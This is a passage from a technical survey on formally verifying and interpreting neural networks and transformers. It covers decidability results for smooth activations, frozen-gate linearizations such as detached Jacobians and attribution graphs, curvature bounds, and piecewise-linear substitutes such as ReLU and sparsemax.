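A verification query asks whether some input and its output together satisfy a given list of linear conditions, which usually describe a violation.

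One direction is a translation. Wherever the network computes y = σ(x), the query gets the condition

$$(e^x + 1)\,y = e^x.$$

Similar conditions describe tanh and τ, and a ReLU becomes a choice between two linear cases. The question about the network then becomes a sentence about real numbers and exponentials, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify these networks.

In the other direction, we start with a perfect verifier and have to use it to decide any sentence with exponentials. A query can only ask whether certain values exist, while a sentence can alternate between "for all" and "there exists". Wilkie proved that every formula with exponentials has an equivalent that uses only "there exists", but nobody knows a general procedure for finding it. Isac and colleagues avoid this problem with another result by Macintyre and Wilkie. It is enough to decide sentences about the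 function

$$e(x) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{1+x^2}\Big),$$

and for these sentences such a procedure is known.

The sentences also multiply variables by each other, while the network multiplies only by fixed weights. Logarithms solve this. For positive numbers, c = ab exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b, and the other signs are separate cases. Similarly, y = e(x) exactly when (1 + x²) ln y = 1. The proof therefore needs only the logarithm. For x of at least 1, it is τ(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, the query can ask for numbers a and b with σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x, which makes a and b the values of the inverse functions. Then a − 2b + τ(x) equals

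$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} - \ln\frac{1+x}{1-x} + \ln(1+x) = \ln x.$$

At x = 0.5, the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, and their sum is −0.693, the logarithm of 0.5.

This proof depends on the logarithmic unit, which few networks use. Isac and colleagues hope to remove this requirement. Until someone does, it remains possible that questions about networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are decidable even if Tarski's problem has a negative answer.

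Networks with SwiGLU layers don't need the logarithmic unit, because they can multiply directly. Since SiLU(a) − SiLU(−a) = a, two gated neurons are enough to compute

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\,b - \mathrm{SiLU}(-a)\,b = ab.$$

Products and SiLU are enough to define the exponential, since for any a other than zero, $y = e^a$ exactly when SiLU(a)(1 + y) = ay. An algorithm that settled every query about SwiGLU layers over the real numbers would therefore settle Tarski's problem too. Conversely, softmax, SiLU and normalization can be written as conditions with exponentials and polynomials, so if Schanuel's conjecture is true, verifying a whole SwiGLU transformer is decidable for a fixed number of tokens.

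### Networks with one hidden layer

Some smooth networks are decidable without any conjecture. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, considered networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids whose inputs lie in given intervals. A change of variables removes the exponentials. If an input y has weight 3/2, for example, set $z = e^{-y/2}$, and the neuron becomes

$$\sigma\!\left(\tfrac32 y + b\right) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b} z^3}.$$

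After multiplying out the denominators, the query contains only polynomials in z and the outputs, and Tarski's original algorithm can decide it.

The theorem by Ivanov and colleagues assumes that $e^b$ is rational for every constant b in the hidden layer, and that the exponentials of the suitably scaled input bounds are rational too. They call this assumption mild because tiny changes to the network can make it true. But computers store b as a rational number, and $e^b$ is irrational for every rational b except zero. As stated, the theorem therefore applies to networks arbitrarily close to a stored network, but usually not to the stored network itself.

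This gap can be closed if all the constants and bounds are rational, because their exponentials are then powers of a single number $t = e^{1/D}$, where D is a common denominator. This t is transcendental, which means that no nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients is zero at t. Tarski's algorithm reduces the query to the signs of finitely many polynomials at t, and computing enough digits reveals each sign. Schanuel's conjecture would play the same role for deeper networks.

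The change of variables works only once. A second layer takes exponentials of the first layer's outputs, so the formula contains exponentials again. SiLU is a problem even in the first layer because it multiplies the sigmoid by the neuron's pre-activation, so the formula contains both the inputs and their exponentials. For sigmoid networks with more layers, Ivanov and colleagues proved decidability only by assuming Schanuel's conjecture.

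### Exact GELU and its approximation

GELU is harder to place because Φ is not built from exponentials by ordinary arithmetic. It comes from the integral

$$\int_0^x e^{-v^2}\,dv,$$

which is the error function, erf, up to a constant factor. Lou van den Dries, Macintyre and David Marker proved that no formula with arithmetic and exponentials defines this integral on the whole real line. As Opris (2022), in *Global Complexification of Real Analytic Restricted Log-Exp-Analytic Functions*, notes, this is true even if the formula can use every analytic function restricted to a bounded box. *Taming the Landscape of Effective Theories* (2021) also lists the error function among those that such formulas cannot define. The translation used for sigmoids therefore fails for exact GELU, and Schanuel's conjecture would not provide an algorithm in this way.

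Many programs replace GELU with the approximation

$$\tfrac12 z\,\Big(1 + \tanh\!\big(0.798\,(z + 0.0447\,z^3)\big)\Big).$$

This formula contains only polynomials and tanh, so it does fall under the conditional result, with its constants stored as rational numbers. The two functions differ by at most about 0.0005, which would rarely matter to a user, but the choice between them affects what logicians can say about decidability.

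Proofs usually concern bounded inputs, and the theorem about the whole line doesn't settle whether exponentials can define the error function on a bounded range. Restricting the range doesn't always make a function definable. Bianconi showed that exponentials cannot define the sine function on any interval. There is also no sign that exact GELU makes verification undecidable. A theorem by Patrick Speissegger, which Opris cites, places the integral in a larger o-minimal structure, so adding the integral doesn't make the whole numbers definable either.

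### Allowing a tolerance

An algorithm doesn't need to recognize an exact zero if we accept a small error. A problem is δ-decidable if an algorithm always ends by correctly answering either that no violation exists or that one exists once every condition is loosened by δ. The first answer is a proof, but the second is only a warning, because the violation may exist only under the loosened conditions. In that case both answers are correct, and the algorithm may return either.

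For example, r = GELU(d) − GELU(−d) − d is zero for every d, so the claim that r never exceeds zero is true. With δ = 0.01, the algorithm can stop as soon as it finds an input where r is above −0.01, and every input qualifies. The algorithm therefore ends, but it may give a warning about a true claim.

Ivanov and colleagues showed that verifying sigmoid networks is δ-decidable. They treat each neuron as a small physical system. For an input x, they start a quantity g at 0.5 and let it change at the rate

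$$\frac{dg}{dt} = x\,g\,(1 - g).$$

At time 1, g equals σ(x). Existing theory covered δ-decidability for systems that follow such equations, as long as an algorithm can compute the functions involved to any accuracy. Exact GELU and its approximation both meet this condition, so the distinction between them no longer matters.

An algorithm that is guaranteed to finish can still be slow. In one study's examples, dReach, the tool with the δ-guarantee, could not handle more than a few dozen variables. The researchers instead used Flow*, which has no such guarantee but handled layers of a few hundred neurons. With it they verified a controller with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each that drives a simulated car up a hill, proving that the car would score at least 90 from any starting position between −0.59 and −0.40. The proof failed between −0.60 and −0.59, and they then found that a start at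 −0.60 scored only 88.

Isac and colleagues report from earlier work that finding a network's largest output to within a given tolerance is NP-complete when the activations are Lipschitz, meaning that their slopes are bounded. Membership in NP is plausible because an input written to enough digits can serve as evidence, since bounded slopes mean that rounding the input changes the output only slightly. By this measure, approximate verification of smooth networks is in the same complexity class as exact verification of ReLU networks.

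Isac and colleagues also proved that any query with linear conditions on the output can become a question about the largest output of a slightly bigger network. To require that two numbers u and v are both at least zero, the bigger network computes

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-v),$$

which is zero if both conditions hold and negative otherwise. For the strict condition u > 0, it takes an extra input ε between 0 and 1, excluding 0, and tests whether u − ε is at least zero. A tolerance blurs this last distinction, because u could then be zero or slightly negative and still pass.

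### Transformers and prompts of any length

So far the inputs have been lists of real numbers of a fixed length. A language model receives a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and the sequence can vary in length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer accepts at least one sequence of tokens, where accepting means that the final output is 1. The transformers it covers are encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. Searching for a prompt that causes a forbidden output is a problem of this kind.

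| Length of the sequence | Arithmetic | Does the encoder accept some sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| any | exact, or with precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | undecidable for encoders with hardmax |
| at most n | any that a computer can carry out | decidable; NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| any | fixed number of bits | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard in general |

The undecidability proof encodes a tiling puzzle, which has a finite set of tile types and rules about which tiles can be neighbours. The problem is to decide whether some triangle of tiles obeys the rules, with given tiles at the start and end. Its rows can record successive states of a computer's memory, so a method for solving every such puzzle would determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible. A sequence of tokens lists the tiles row by row. The first two layers of the encoder work out the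 row and column of each token. Attention heads in the third layer look up each tile's neighbours and check the rules. If i is the row number, counting from zero, the tile in the same column of the next row is i + 1 tokens ahead. The fourth layer collects any errors, and the encoder accepts exactly the valid tilings.

The proof needs position vectors that grow without limit, and heads that give all their weight to the highest score. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the proof also works with softmax. The heads also attend to later tokens, so the construction doesn't directly apply to a model that reads left to right.

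If sequences are limited to length $n$, a program can settle the question by trying them all, but only in principle, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{4699}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. The problem is NP-complete if its difficulty is measured against $n$, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured against the number of digits in $n$, because a guessed sequence can then be exponentially longer than the description of the problem.

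These results assume that a computer can carry out each run exactly. This assumption is restrictive when softmax acts on exact real numbers, because even for a single prompt, deciding whether two outputs are exactly equal means testing whether an expression with many exponentials is zero.

With fixed-width arithmetic, an algorithm can decide whether a model accepts at least one sequence, even with no limit on length. The arithmetic has only finitely many numbers, so the model can't distinguish all long sequences. For softmax and hardmax with repeating position vectors, Sälzer and colleagues proved that every very long accepted sequence contains a stretch that can be removed without changing the answer. So if the model accepts any sequence at all, it accepts one of at most exponential length, and searching up to that length is enough.

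### Computer arithmetic

A deployed network also has finitely many possible inputs of any fixed size, so every question about them is decidable by trying them all. For an image of 784 pixels with 16-bit values, there are $2^{12544}$ inputs to try. Rounding doesn't make the worst case easier. Isac and colleagues cite a result that verifying quantized ReLU networks, which run on numbers with few bits, is PSPACE-hard when the property concerns the bits themselves. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes all of NP.

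The code that computes smooth functions often contains if-statements. A typical routine for the exponential writes x as k ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r lies between −0.35 and 0.35. It approximates $e^r$ by a polynomial and multiplies the result by $2^k$. Separate branches handle results that are too large or too small. Routines for the error function commonly use different formulas on different ranges.

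These branches give finitely many paths, but they have none of the advantages of a ReLU network's paths. In 32-bit arithmetic, k can take about 250 values, so a single exponential has about 250 main cases, and attention computes an exponential for every score. The boundaries between cases depend on the choice of routine and have little to do with the network's behaviour, since the formulas on both sides give nearly the same values there. Within each case the formula is still curved, and the computed function isn't exactly a polynomial because the computer rounds after every operation. A bit-level solver can represent this rounding exactly, but it has to treat every multiplication and addition as a circuit of logic gates.

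Most of the proofs in earlier sections concern a network that computes with exact real numbers, and they can fail for the program that runs. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and evaluates r at d = 1.8. It rounds GELU(1.8) to 1.74 and GELU(−1.8) to −0.0647. If it first subtracts d and then the second GELU, it gets

$$(1.74 - 1.80) + 0.0647 = 0.0047,$$

so the claim that r never exceeds zero is false for this computer. If it subtracts the two GELU values first, it gets 1.80 after rounding, and r is zero. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of the additions still matters. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, so adding 1 a thousand times changes nothing. Adding the thousand ones together first gives 3,048.

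Some failures are much larger than a rounding error. For example, softmax of two scores of 100 gives each token a weight of 0.5, but a 32-bit program that computes $e^{100}$ directly overflows, divides infinity by infinity, and returns NaN ("not a number"). Subtracting the largest score from every score first prevents this. The two formulas are equal over the real numbers, so a proof about real numbers doesn't distinguish the program that fails from the one that works.

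To cover the deployed program, a proof must rule out such overflows and bound the rounding error of every operation, much like the error bands for straight-line approximations. The bounds must hold for every order in which the hardware might add the numbers. A property proved over the real numbers then also holds for the program if its margin is larger than the total rounding error.

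## Is a language model linear once its gates and attention weights are frozen?

A proof about a set of inputs has to account for the curve of every activation and every shift in attention. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained models arrive at their answers, often examine one prompt at a time. For a single prompt, they can remove the curves by treating some of the model's intermediate values as constants. The result is a linear map that gives exactly the model's output for that prompt, as the affine function of a ReLU path does. Unlike that affine function, the map isn't guaranteed to be correct on any region of other inputs.

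### Freezing a gate

SiLU's gate σ(z) is 0.731 at z = 1. If we hold the gate at that value while z varies, the neuron becomes the linear function 0.731z, which matches SiLU's output at z = 1.

The frozen slope is not the derivative. As z rises, the gate opens further, and the derivative includes this effect:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}'(z) = \sigma(z) + z\,\sigma(z)\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big).$$

At z = 1 this is 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928, so the tangent is 0.928z − 0.197.

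| z | SiLU | Frozen map | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.731 | −1.124 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.197 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1.659 |

Close to z = 1, the tangent is far more accurate than the frozen map. Reducing the step from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the frozen map's error by about ten and the tangent's by about a hundred. The frozen slope can also have the wrong sign. At z = −2, it is 0.12, while the derivative is −0.09.

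The frozen map is the line through the origin and the point (1, 0.731), so it is also exact at z = 0, where the tangent is not.

### Freezing a whole model

The same method works on the other operations of a transformer block. In attention, we freeze the weights $a_{ij}$ that the model computed for the prompt, so the output $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ becomes linear in the value vectors $v_j$. In normalization, we freeze the denominator. In a SwiGLU layer, we can freeze the whole factor SiLU(xW), which leaves the linear factor xV.

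For example, RMSNorm divides the vector (3, 4) by 3.54 and returns (0.85, 1.13). With the denominator frozen, doubling the vector doubles the output. In the real RMSNorm the denominator doubles too, so the output is still (0.85, 1.13). Since scaling the vector doesn't change the real output, multiplying RMSNorm's matrix of derivatives at (3, 4) by that vector gives zero, while the frozen map gives (0.85, 1.13).

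Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applied the trick to complete models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. Software for training networks computes derivatives automatically, and a "detach" command makes it treat a chosen number as a constant. Golden detached the gates, the attention weights and the normalization denominators, then computed the Jacobian, the matrix of all first derivatives. This "detached Jacobian" consists of one matrix $J_i$ for each input token, and the model's final vector, from which it predicts the next token, is

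$$y = \sum_i J_i\,x_i.$$

There is no constant term because the linear layers in these models add no constants. For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, and computing all of them for an eight-token prompt took about ten seconds.

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), reports a relative error of about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one part in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic, the error was below $10^{-13}$. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same input vectors gave a result far from the output.

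### Comparison with a ReLU path

Golden builds on work by Sreyas Mohan and colleagues, who studied ReLU networks that remove noise from images. In a ReLU network without added constants, the ordinary Jacobian times the input gives the output, because a ReLU's gate is constant on each side of zero and freezing it doesn't change the Jacobian. This generally fails for smooth gates, which vary continuously with their input.

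| Property | ReLU path | Frozen map of a smooth model |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the chosen input | exact | exact |
| Other inputs on which the same map is exact | a region with flat sides | at most a set of zero volume |
| Path condition | linear inequalities | none |
| Relation to the derivative | equal inside the region | generally different |
| Number of different maps | finite | usually infinite |
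| What determines the map | the network and the input | also the choice of factors to freeze |

The frozen SiLU from above matches the real one only at z = 0 and z = 1. A frozen RMSNorm matches the real one for all vectors with the same length as the original, but these form the surface of a sphere, which has no volume. A language model that ends with normalization has no linear regions, so no choice of frozen factors can reproduce its output throughout a region.

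The first version of Golden's paper called the models "locally linear", but the later one calls them "pointwise" linear and warns that the matrices change greatly a short distance from the input. Golden adds that this may matter less for language models, whose inputs are always vectors of actual tokens. But a verifier would still have to compute new matrices for every prompt, and running the model gives the same outputs with less work.

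### Is exact reconstruction a finding?

Exact reconstruction alone tells us almost nothing about a model. Take any function, however complicated, and let y be its output for a nonzero input x. The matrix

$$M = \frac{y\,x^\top}{|x|^2}$$

satisfies Mx = y. This would work even if y came from a lookup table. Golden's matrices reproduce the output for a similar reason, since the frozen factors multiply the remaining ones exactly as they did in the original calculation. The remaining error depends on the precision of the arithmetic, as we would expect if rounding were its only source. The small error therefore confirms that the software froze the intended factors, but it isn't evidence that the model is nearly linear.

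Reconstructing the output also doesn't determine which factors to freeze. Suppose a unit multiplies a by b, with current values a = 2 and b = 3. Freezing a gives the map 2b, freezing b gives 3a, and both return 6. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a rule that divides the credit equally, which here gives 1.5a + b and also returns 6. The first map attributes the output entirely to b, the second entirely to a, and the third half to each.

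Researchers had already used such rules to explain individual predictions. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) froze attention weights and normalization denominators so that the contributions assigned to the inputs add up to the output. The sum is exact because the rules were designed to make it so, and the paper describes them as "conservative by design".

Golden's analysis is still informative, because the matrices contain the model's own weights and their structure is not fixed in advance. Golden studied them with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of terms. Each term measures how far a vector points in one input direction, multiplies that amount by a number called the singular value, and returns the result in one output direction.

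A few terms dominated. Golden measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. On average, the squared singular values of all the other terms added up to only about 1 percent of the largest square in Qwen and 6 percent in Llama. Golden concludes that the models work in very low-dimensional subspaces. This holds for one prompt at a time. Different prompts have different matrices, so a model may use many more dimensions overall.

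The directions often correspond to recognizable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The strongest output directions matched words such as "most" and "first", and the input directions matched "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated words. In Qwen 3 14B, such words became clear only around layer 25.

Golden also applied matrices to prompts other than the ones they were computed for, where the construction gives no guarantee about the result. Golden computed a matrix at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the tokens of "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into the model's state at that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued the second prompt with the Golden Gate Bridge. This is better evidence that the matrix carries meaning, but Golden presents it as a pilot, with one prompt for each of three models. If one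 term dominates the matrix, the method comes close to adding a fixed vector, which is already a common way to steer a model.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Jafari and colleagues tested frozen maps more directly, by using them to predict what happens when part of a model changes. The standard experiment, activation patching, replaces one component's output with its value on another prompt and measures the effect on the answer, which requires a separate run for each replacement. A faster method estimates the effect by multiplying the change in the component's output by the ordinary derivative. Their method, RelP, replaces that derivative with the slope of a frozen map.

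The test used 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the ordinary derivative. RelP's gains were largest for feed-forward outputs and for the running sum of layer outputs passed from block to block.

Jafari and colleagues attribute the poor result of the ordinary derivative to noisy gradients in deep networks. A frozen map can also do better for another reason, which a single SiLU shows. If its input z changes from −2 to 0, its output rises by 0.24. The frozen map predicts exactly this, because it passes through the origin, while the tangent predicts a fall of 0.18. Replacing a component is a large change, and the derivative is guaranteed to be accurate only for small ones.

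But a high correlation doesn't limit the error for any single component. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) therefore uses RelP only to find neurons that might matter, then tests them with real interventions.

### Chains of weights through attention

Freezing attention also brings back the other kind of path, the chain of weights from input to output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used such chains in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* to study small attention-only transformers. *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (2025) explains that their approach separates two jobs of a head. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves.

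Let the rows of X be the token vectors. For a layer with one head, let A be its table of attention weights and W the product of its value and output matrices. If A is fixed and we leave out normalization, the layer turns X into X + AXW. Two such layers give

$$X + A_1 X W_1 + A_2 X W_2 + A_2 A_1 X W_1 W_2.$$

The first term passes through neither head, the next two pass through one head each, and the last passes through both. Suppose the second head attends to a token with weight 0.8, and at that token the first head attends to an earlier token with weight 0.9. The last term then carries the earlier token's information with weight 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

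Unlike in a ReLU network, every chain that the mask on later tokens allows is active to some degree. An input can take $(H+1)^L$ chains of heads through L layers with H heads each, counting the option of skipping a layer. Two layers of 12 heads have 169 chains, and 12 layers of 12 heads have about 23 trillion.

Normalization makes the strength of a chain depend on the input. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) splits layer normalization into fixed linear parts, which it merges into the neighbouring weights, and one factor per token, the reciprocal of the standard deviation. This factor changes with the input at every step of the chain. If it varied by 10 percent in either direction at each of three steps, the chain's strength could fall by 27 percent or rise by 33 percent.

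### Attribution graphs

Larger models also have feed-forward layers, whose neurons are often hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a substitute for these layers made of many units, called features, of which only about a hundred are active for any one token. Many features respond to a recognizable concept, such as the word "Sally" or the start of an acronym. When the largest substitute replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts.

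To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the substitute's remaining errors back in as constants and freeze the attention weights and normalization denominators. The resulting local model matches the original exactly on that prompt. Its connections form an attribution graph, in which the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Each contribution is the source's activation times a fixed coefficient, which is a sum over many chains of weights.

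The features use an activation function that returns zero below a threshold and leaves its input unchanged above it. Everything else in the local model is linear, so the local model has finitely many activation patterns and linear path conditions. It has paths in the full sense, but it is a substitute built for one prompt, and a proof about its paths would not apply to the original model.

The two models again agree exactly on the prompt by construction, so Ameisen and colleagues compared how they respond to changes. One layer after a change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers. They suspect that the frozen normalization denominators caused much of the error in the size of the responses.

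### Why did attention choose those weights?

A graph with frozen attention can trace information from one token to another but cannot explain why the model moved it. For example, one prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and breaks off in its second sentence just after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but leaves out the interesting step, that attention found "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

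Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address the problem by going back to the scores before softmax. Suppose the vector on the query side is a sum of features $\sum_a \alpha_a u_a$, and the vector on the key side is $\sum_b \beta_b w_b$. Because the score is bilinear, it is a sum over pairs of features:

$$s = \sum_a \sum_b \alpha_a\,\beta_b\;u_a^\top W_{QK}\,w_b,$$

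where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices and includes the usual scaling. Constants and errors in the feature description add further terms. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs to rank.

In the "Sally" example, the heads that carried the name attended partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for aunts.

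More surprisingly, when they asked the model whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour was correct, and another group did so if it wasn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

The method explains scores better than attention weights, because softmax makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores. A score of 2 gives a weight of 0.67 when the other two scores are 1 and 0, but only 0.26 when they are 3 and 0. Explaining a weight therefore also requires explaining the other tokens' scores, and Kamath and colleagues still have to search for the important ones by hand. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. Their method needs only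 one run of the model and no replacement layers.

### Giving a linearization a region

To use a linear map in a proof, we need a limit on its error over a whole set of inputs. For the tangent, a bound on second derivatives provides one. If the second derivative of f in every direction is at most M in size throughout a ball of radius r around $x_0$, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\big|f(x) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0)\big| \le \tfrac12 M r^2$$

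for every x in the ball. The second derivative of SiLU is never larger than 0.5 in size, so the tangent at z = 1 is within 0.0025 of the curve for all z between 0.9 and 1.1. The largest actual error there is about 0.0016.

A frozen gate can have a region too, but the guarantee is weaker. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so the frozen map's error is at most |z|r/4, or 0.0275 on the same range. This bound shrinks in proportion to r, while the bound for the tangent shrinks in proportion to r².

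The tangent bound can show how far an answer is safe from small changes. Suppose the correct token leads every other token by at least 1 at the current input, and the gradient of each lead has length 2. The answer cannot change within a radius r as long as

$$1 - 2r - \tfrac12 M r^2 > 0.$$

With M = 0, as in a ReLU network when the ball stays inside one linear region, this holds up to r = 0.5. The safe radius falls to 0.29 with M = 10 and to 0.043 with M = 1,000.

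*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) uses bounds of this kind to limit a network's output over a set of inputs. For small enough sets, these bounds are strictly tighter than bounds that use only the output at the centre and a limit on the slope. CROWN's planes also hold over a region but need not match the gradient at any point.

The hard part is finding an M that holds throughout the region. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a formula for feed-forward networks with smooth activations. In a direction v, the second derivative of an output is

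$$\sum_k F_k\,f''(z_k)\,(b_k \cdot v)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all hidden neurons, f is the activation function, $b_k$ is the gradient of neuron k's pre-activation with respect to the input, and $F_k$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that neuron's activation. The steepness of the earlier layers enters as a square. If ten layers could each double a change in the input, the squared term could reach $2^{20}$, or about a million, and the safe radius would be tiny.

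In a transformer, M must also cover the products and softmax in attention, and normalization. Normalization curves most sharply where a vector's entries are nearly equal, because it then divides by a small standard deviation. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) bounds the second derivatives of layer normalization's scaling factor by two terms, one divided by the cube of the smallest standard deviation and the other by its fifth power. Halving that standard deviation multiplies the first term by 8 and the second by 32, so a verifier first has to prove that no allowed input brings the standard deviation close to zero.

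## Can a transformer be built that has finitely many paths?

A developer can build a language model from operations that have finitely many simple pieces, instead of trying to bound the curved operations as the methods described so far do. Substitutes exist for the activations, softmax and normalization, and most of them have reduced accuracy only slightly in tests. Attention still multiplies quantities that depend on the input, so the resulting transformer has finitely many paths, but its path conditions are not linear.

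### ReLU in language models

The ReLU is the obvious substitute for GELU and SiLU, since the original transformer used it. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model several times from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing only the activation. The ReLU, GELU and SiLU versions performed about equally well. The researchers were interested in ReLU for speed, because it often outputs exactly zero and a computer can skip the weights that would multiply a zero.

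They also converted existing models by replacing GELU with ReLU in Falcon 7B and SiLU with ReLU in Llama 7B, then training both models on another 30 billion tokens. Average accuracy on nine standard tests fell from 66.8 to 65.2 percent for Falcon and from 68.4 to 67.1 percent for Llama.

Most developers have nevertheless stayed with smooth activations. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that current models mostly use gated layers with SiLU or GELU. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, measured a small advantage for SiLU in models with 1.5 billion parameters:

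| Feed-forward layer | Pieces | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gated, with SiLU | curved | 47.1% |
| Gated, with ReLU | zero or quadratic | 46.4% |
| Ungated, with ReLU | affine | 46.6% |

Only the ungated layer is piecewise linear, and it scored half a percentage point below the gated SiLU layer. Differences this small may be partly chance, and these models trained on only 30 billion tokens.

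Cetin and colleagues also added a training penalty that pushes activations toward zero. On average, a token then turned on only 29 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer, and accuracy was still 46.2 percent. Such a model might be easier to verify, because a neuron that provably stays off can be left out of the calculation. But a neuron that is off for one input can turn on for a nearby one, and Cetin and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens.

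Newer conversion methods try to keep the training advantages of smooth activations. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that training with SiLU first and switching to ReLU for a final stage gives much better models than using ReLU throughout. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that another method, TurboSparse, applies a ReLU to both factors of a SwiGLU layer and recovers most of the original performance with further training, though the product of two ReLUs is still quadratic when both are on.

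LeakyReLU returns z when z is positive and αz when z is negative, for some small positive α. Like the ReLU, it has two affine pieces, but neither is flat, so a neuron can't get stuck at zero during training. Somani (2026) chose it for that reason in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*.

### Squared ReLU

Some large current models use the square of the ReLU. *Primer* (2021) showed that this activation works well in transformers and that it equals a ReLU-gated unit whose two weight matrices are the same, since ReLU(z) · z = ReLU(z)². The main example is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family, which includes a model with 31.6 billion parameters (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025) and, as its largest member, one with 550 billion (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026).

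A squared ReLU keeps the branch at zero, but its "on" piece is a parabola, so after t such layers the polynomial degree can reach $2^t$. Verification also becomes harder, because a neuron that is provably on is no longer affine. If the input provably lies between 0 and 10, an ordinary ReLU needs no relaxation, but a linear relaxation of the squared version puts it between the chord 10z and the parallel tangent 10z − 25, which are 25 apart.

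Large inputs do occur. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) found that a few neurons in the early layers of small language models produce very large values, which squaring amplifies. Limiting the squared activations to 15 gave worse performance than limiting them to 50, which suggests that the large values carry information.

Squared ReLU may also perform worse relative to SwiGLU as models grow. Loshchilov and Ginsburg's *Training nGPT* (2026) compared the two at six sizes, from 1 to 30 billion parameters, in a normalized variant of the Nemotron 3 architecture. SwiGLU had the lower loss (prediction error) at every size, and its advantage in training loss grew from 0.4 to 1.0 percent. They estimate that the largest gap is equivalent to 15 to 20 percent of the training time, even though SwiGLU runs slightly slower, and they recommend switching to SwiGLU.

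Nemotron 3 models contain another hard branch. Each expert layer of the Ultra model holds 512 small feed-forward networks, and a router sends each token to 22 of them, which allows about $2 \times 10^{38}$ choices per token and layer. The choice depends on the token's content, unlike the fixed mask on later tokens. But these models also use smooth operations, such as RMSNorm and the router's sigmoid gates in the Nano model, so they are not piecewise polynomial even when the choice of experts is fixed.

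### Sparsemax

Sparsemax replaces softmax with an operation that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, define it as the projection of the scores onto the simplex, the set of all lists of nonnegative numbers that sum to one:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(s) = \underset{a \,\in\, \text{simplex}}{\arg\min} \sum_j (a_j - s_j)^2.$$

In other words, it returns the list of attention weights closest to the scores. The solution subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero,

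$$a_j = \max(0,\; s_j - \tau),$$

with τ chosen so that the weights sum to one.

With scores of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.1, giving weight to all three keys would make τ equal to (1.9 − 1)/3 = 0.3 and the third weight −0.4, but weights can't be negative. With only the first two keys, τ is (2.0 − 1)/2 = 0.5, and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.51, 0.35 and 0.14.

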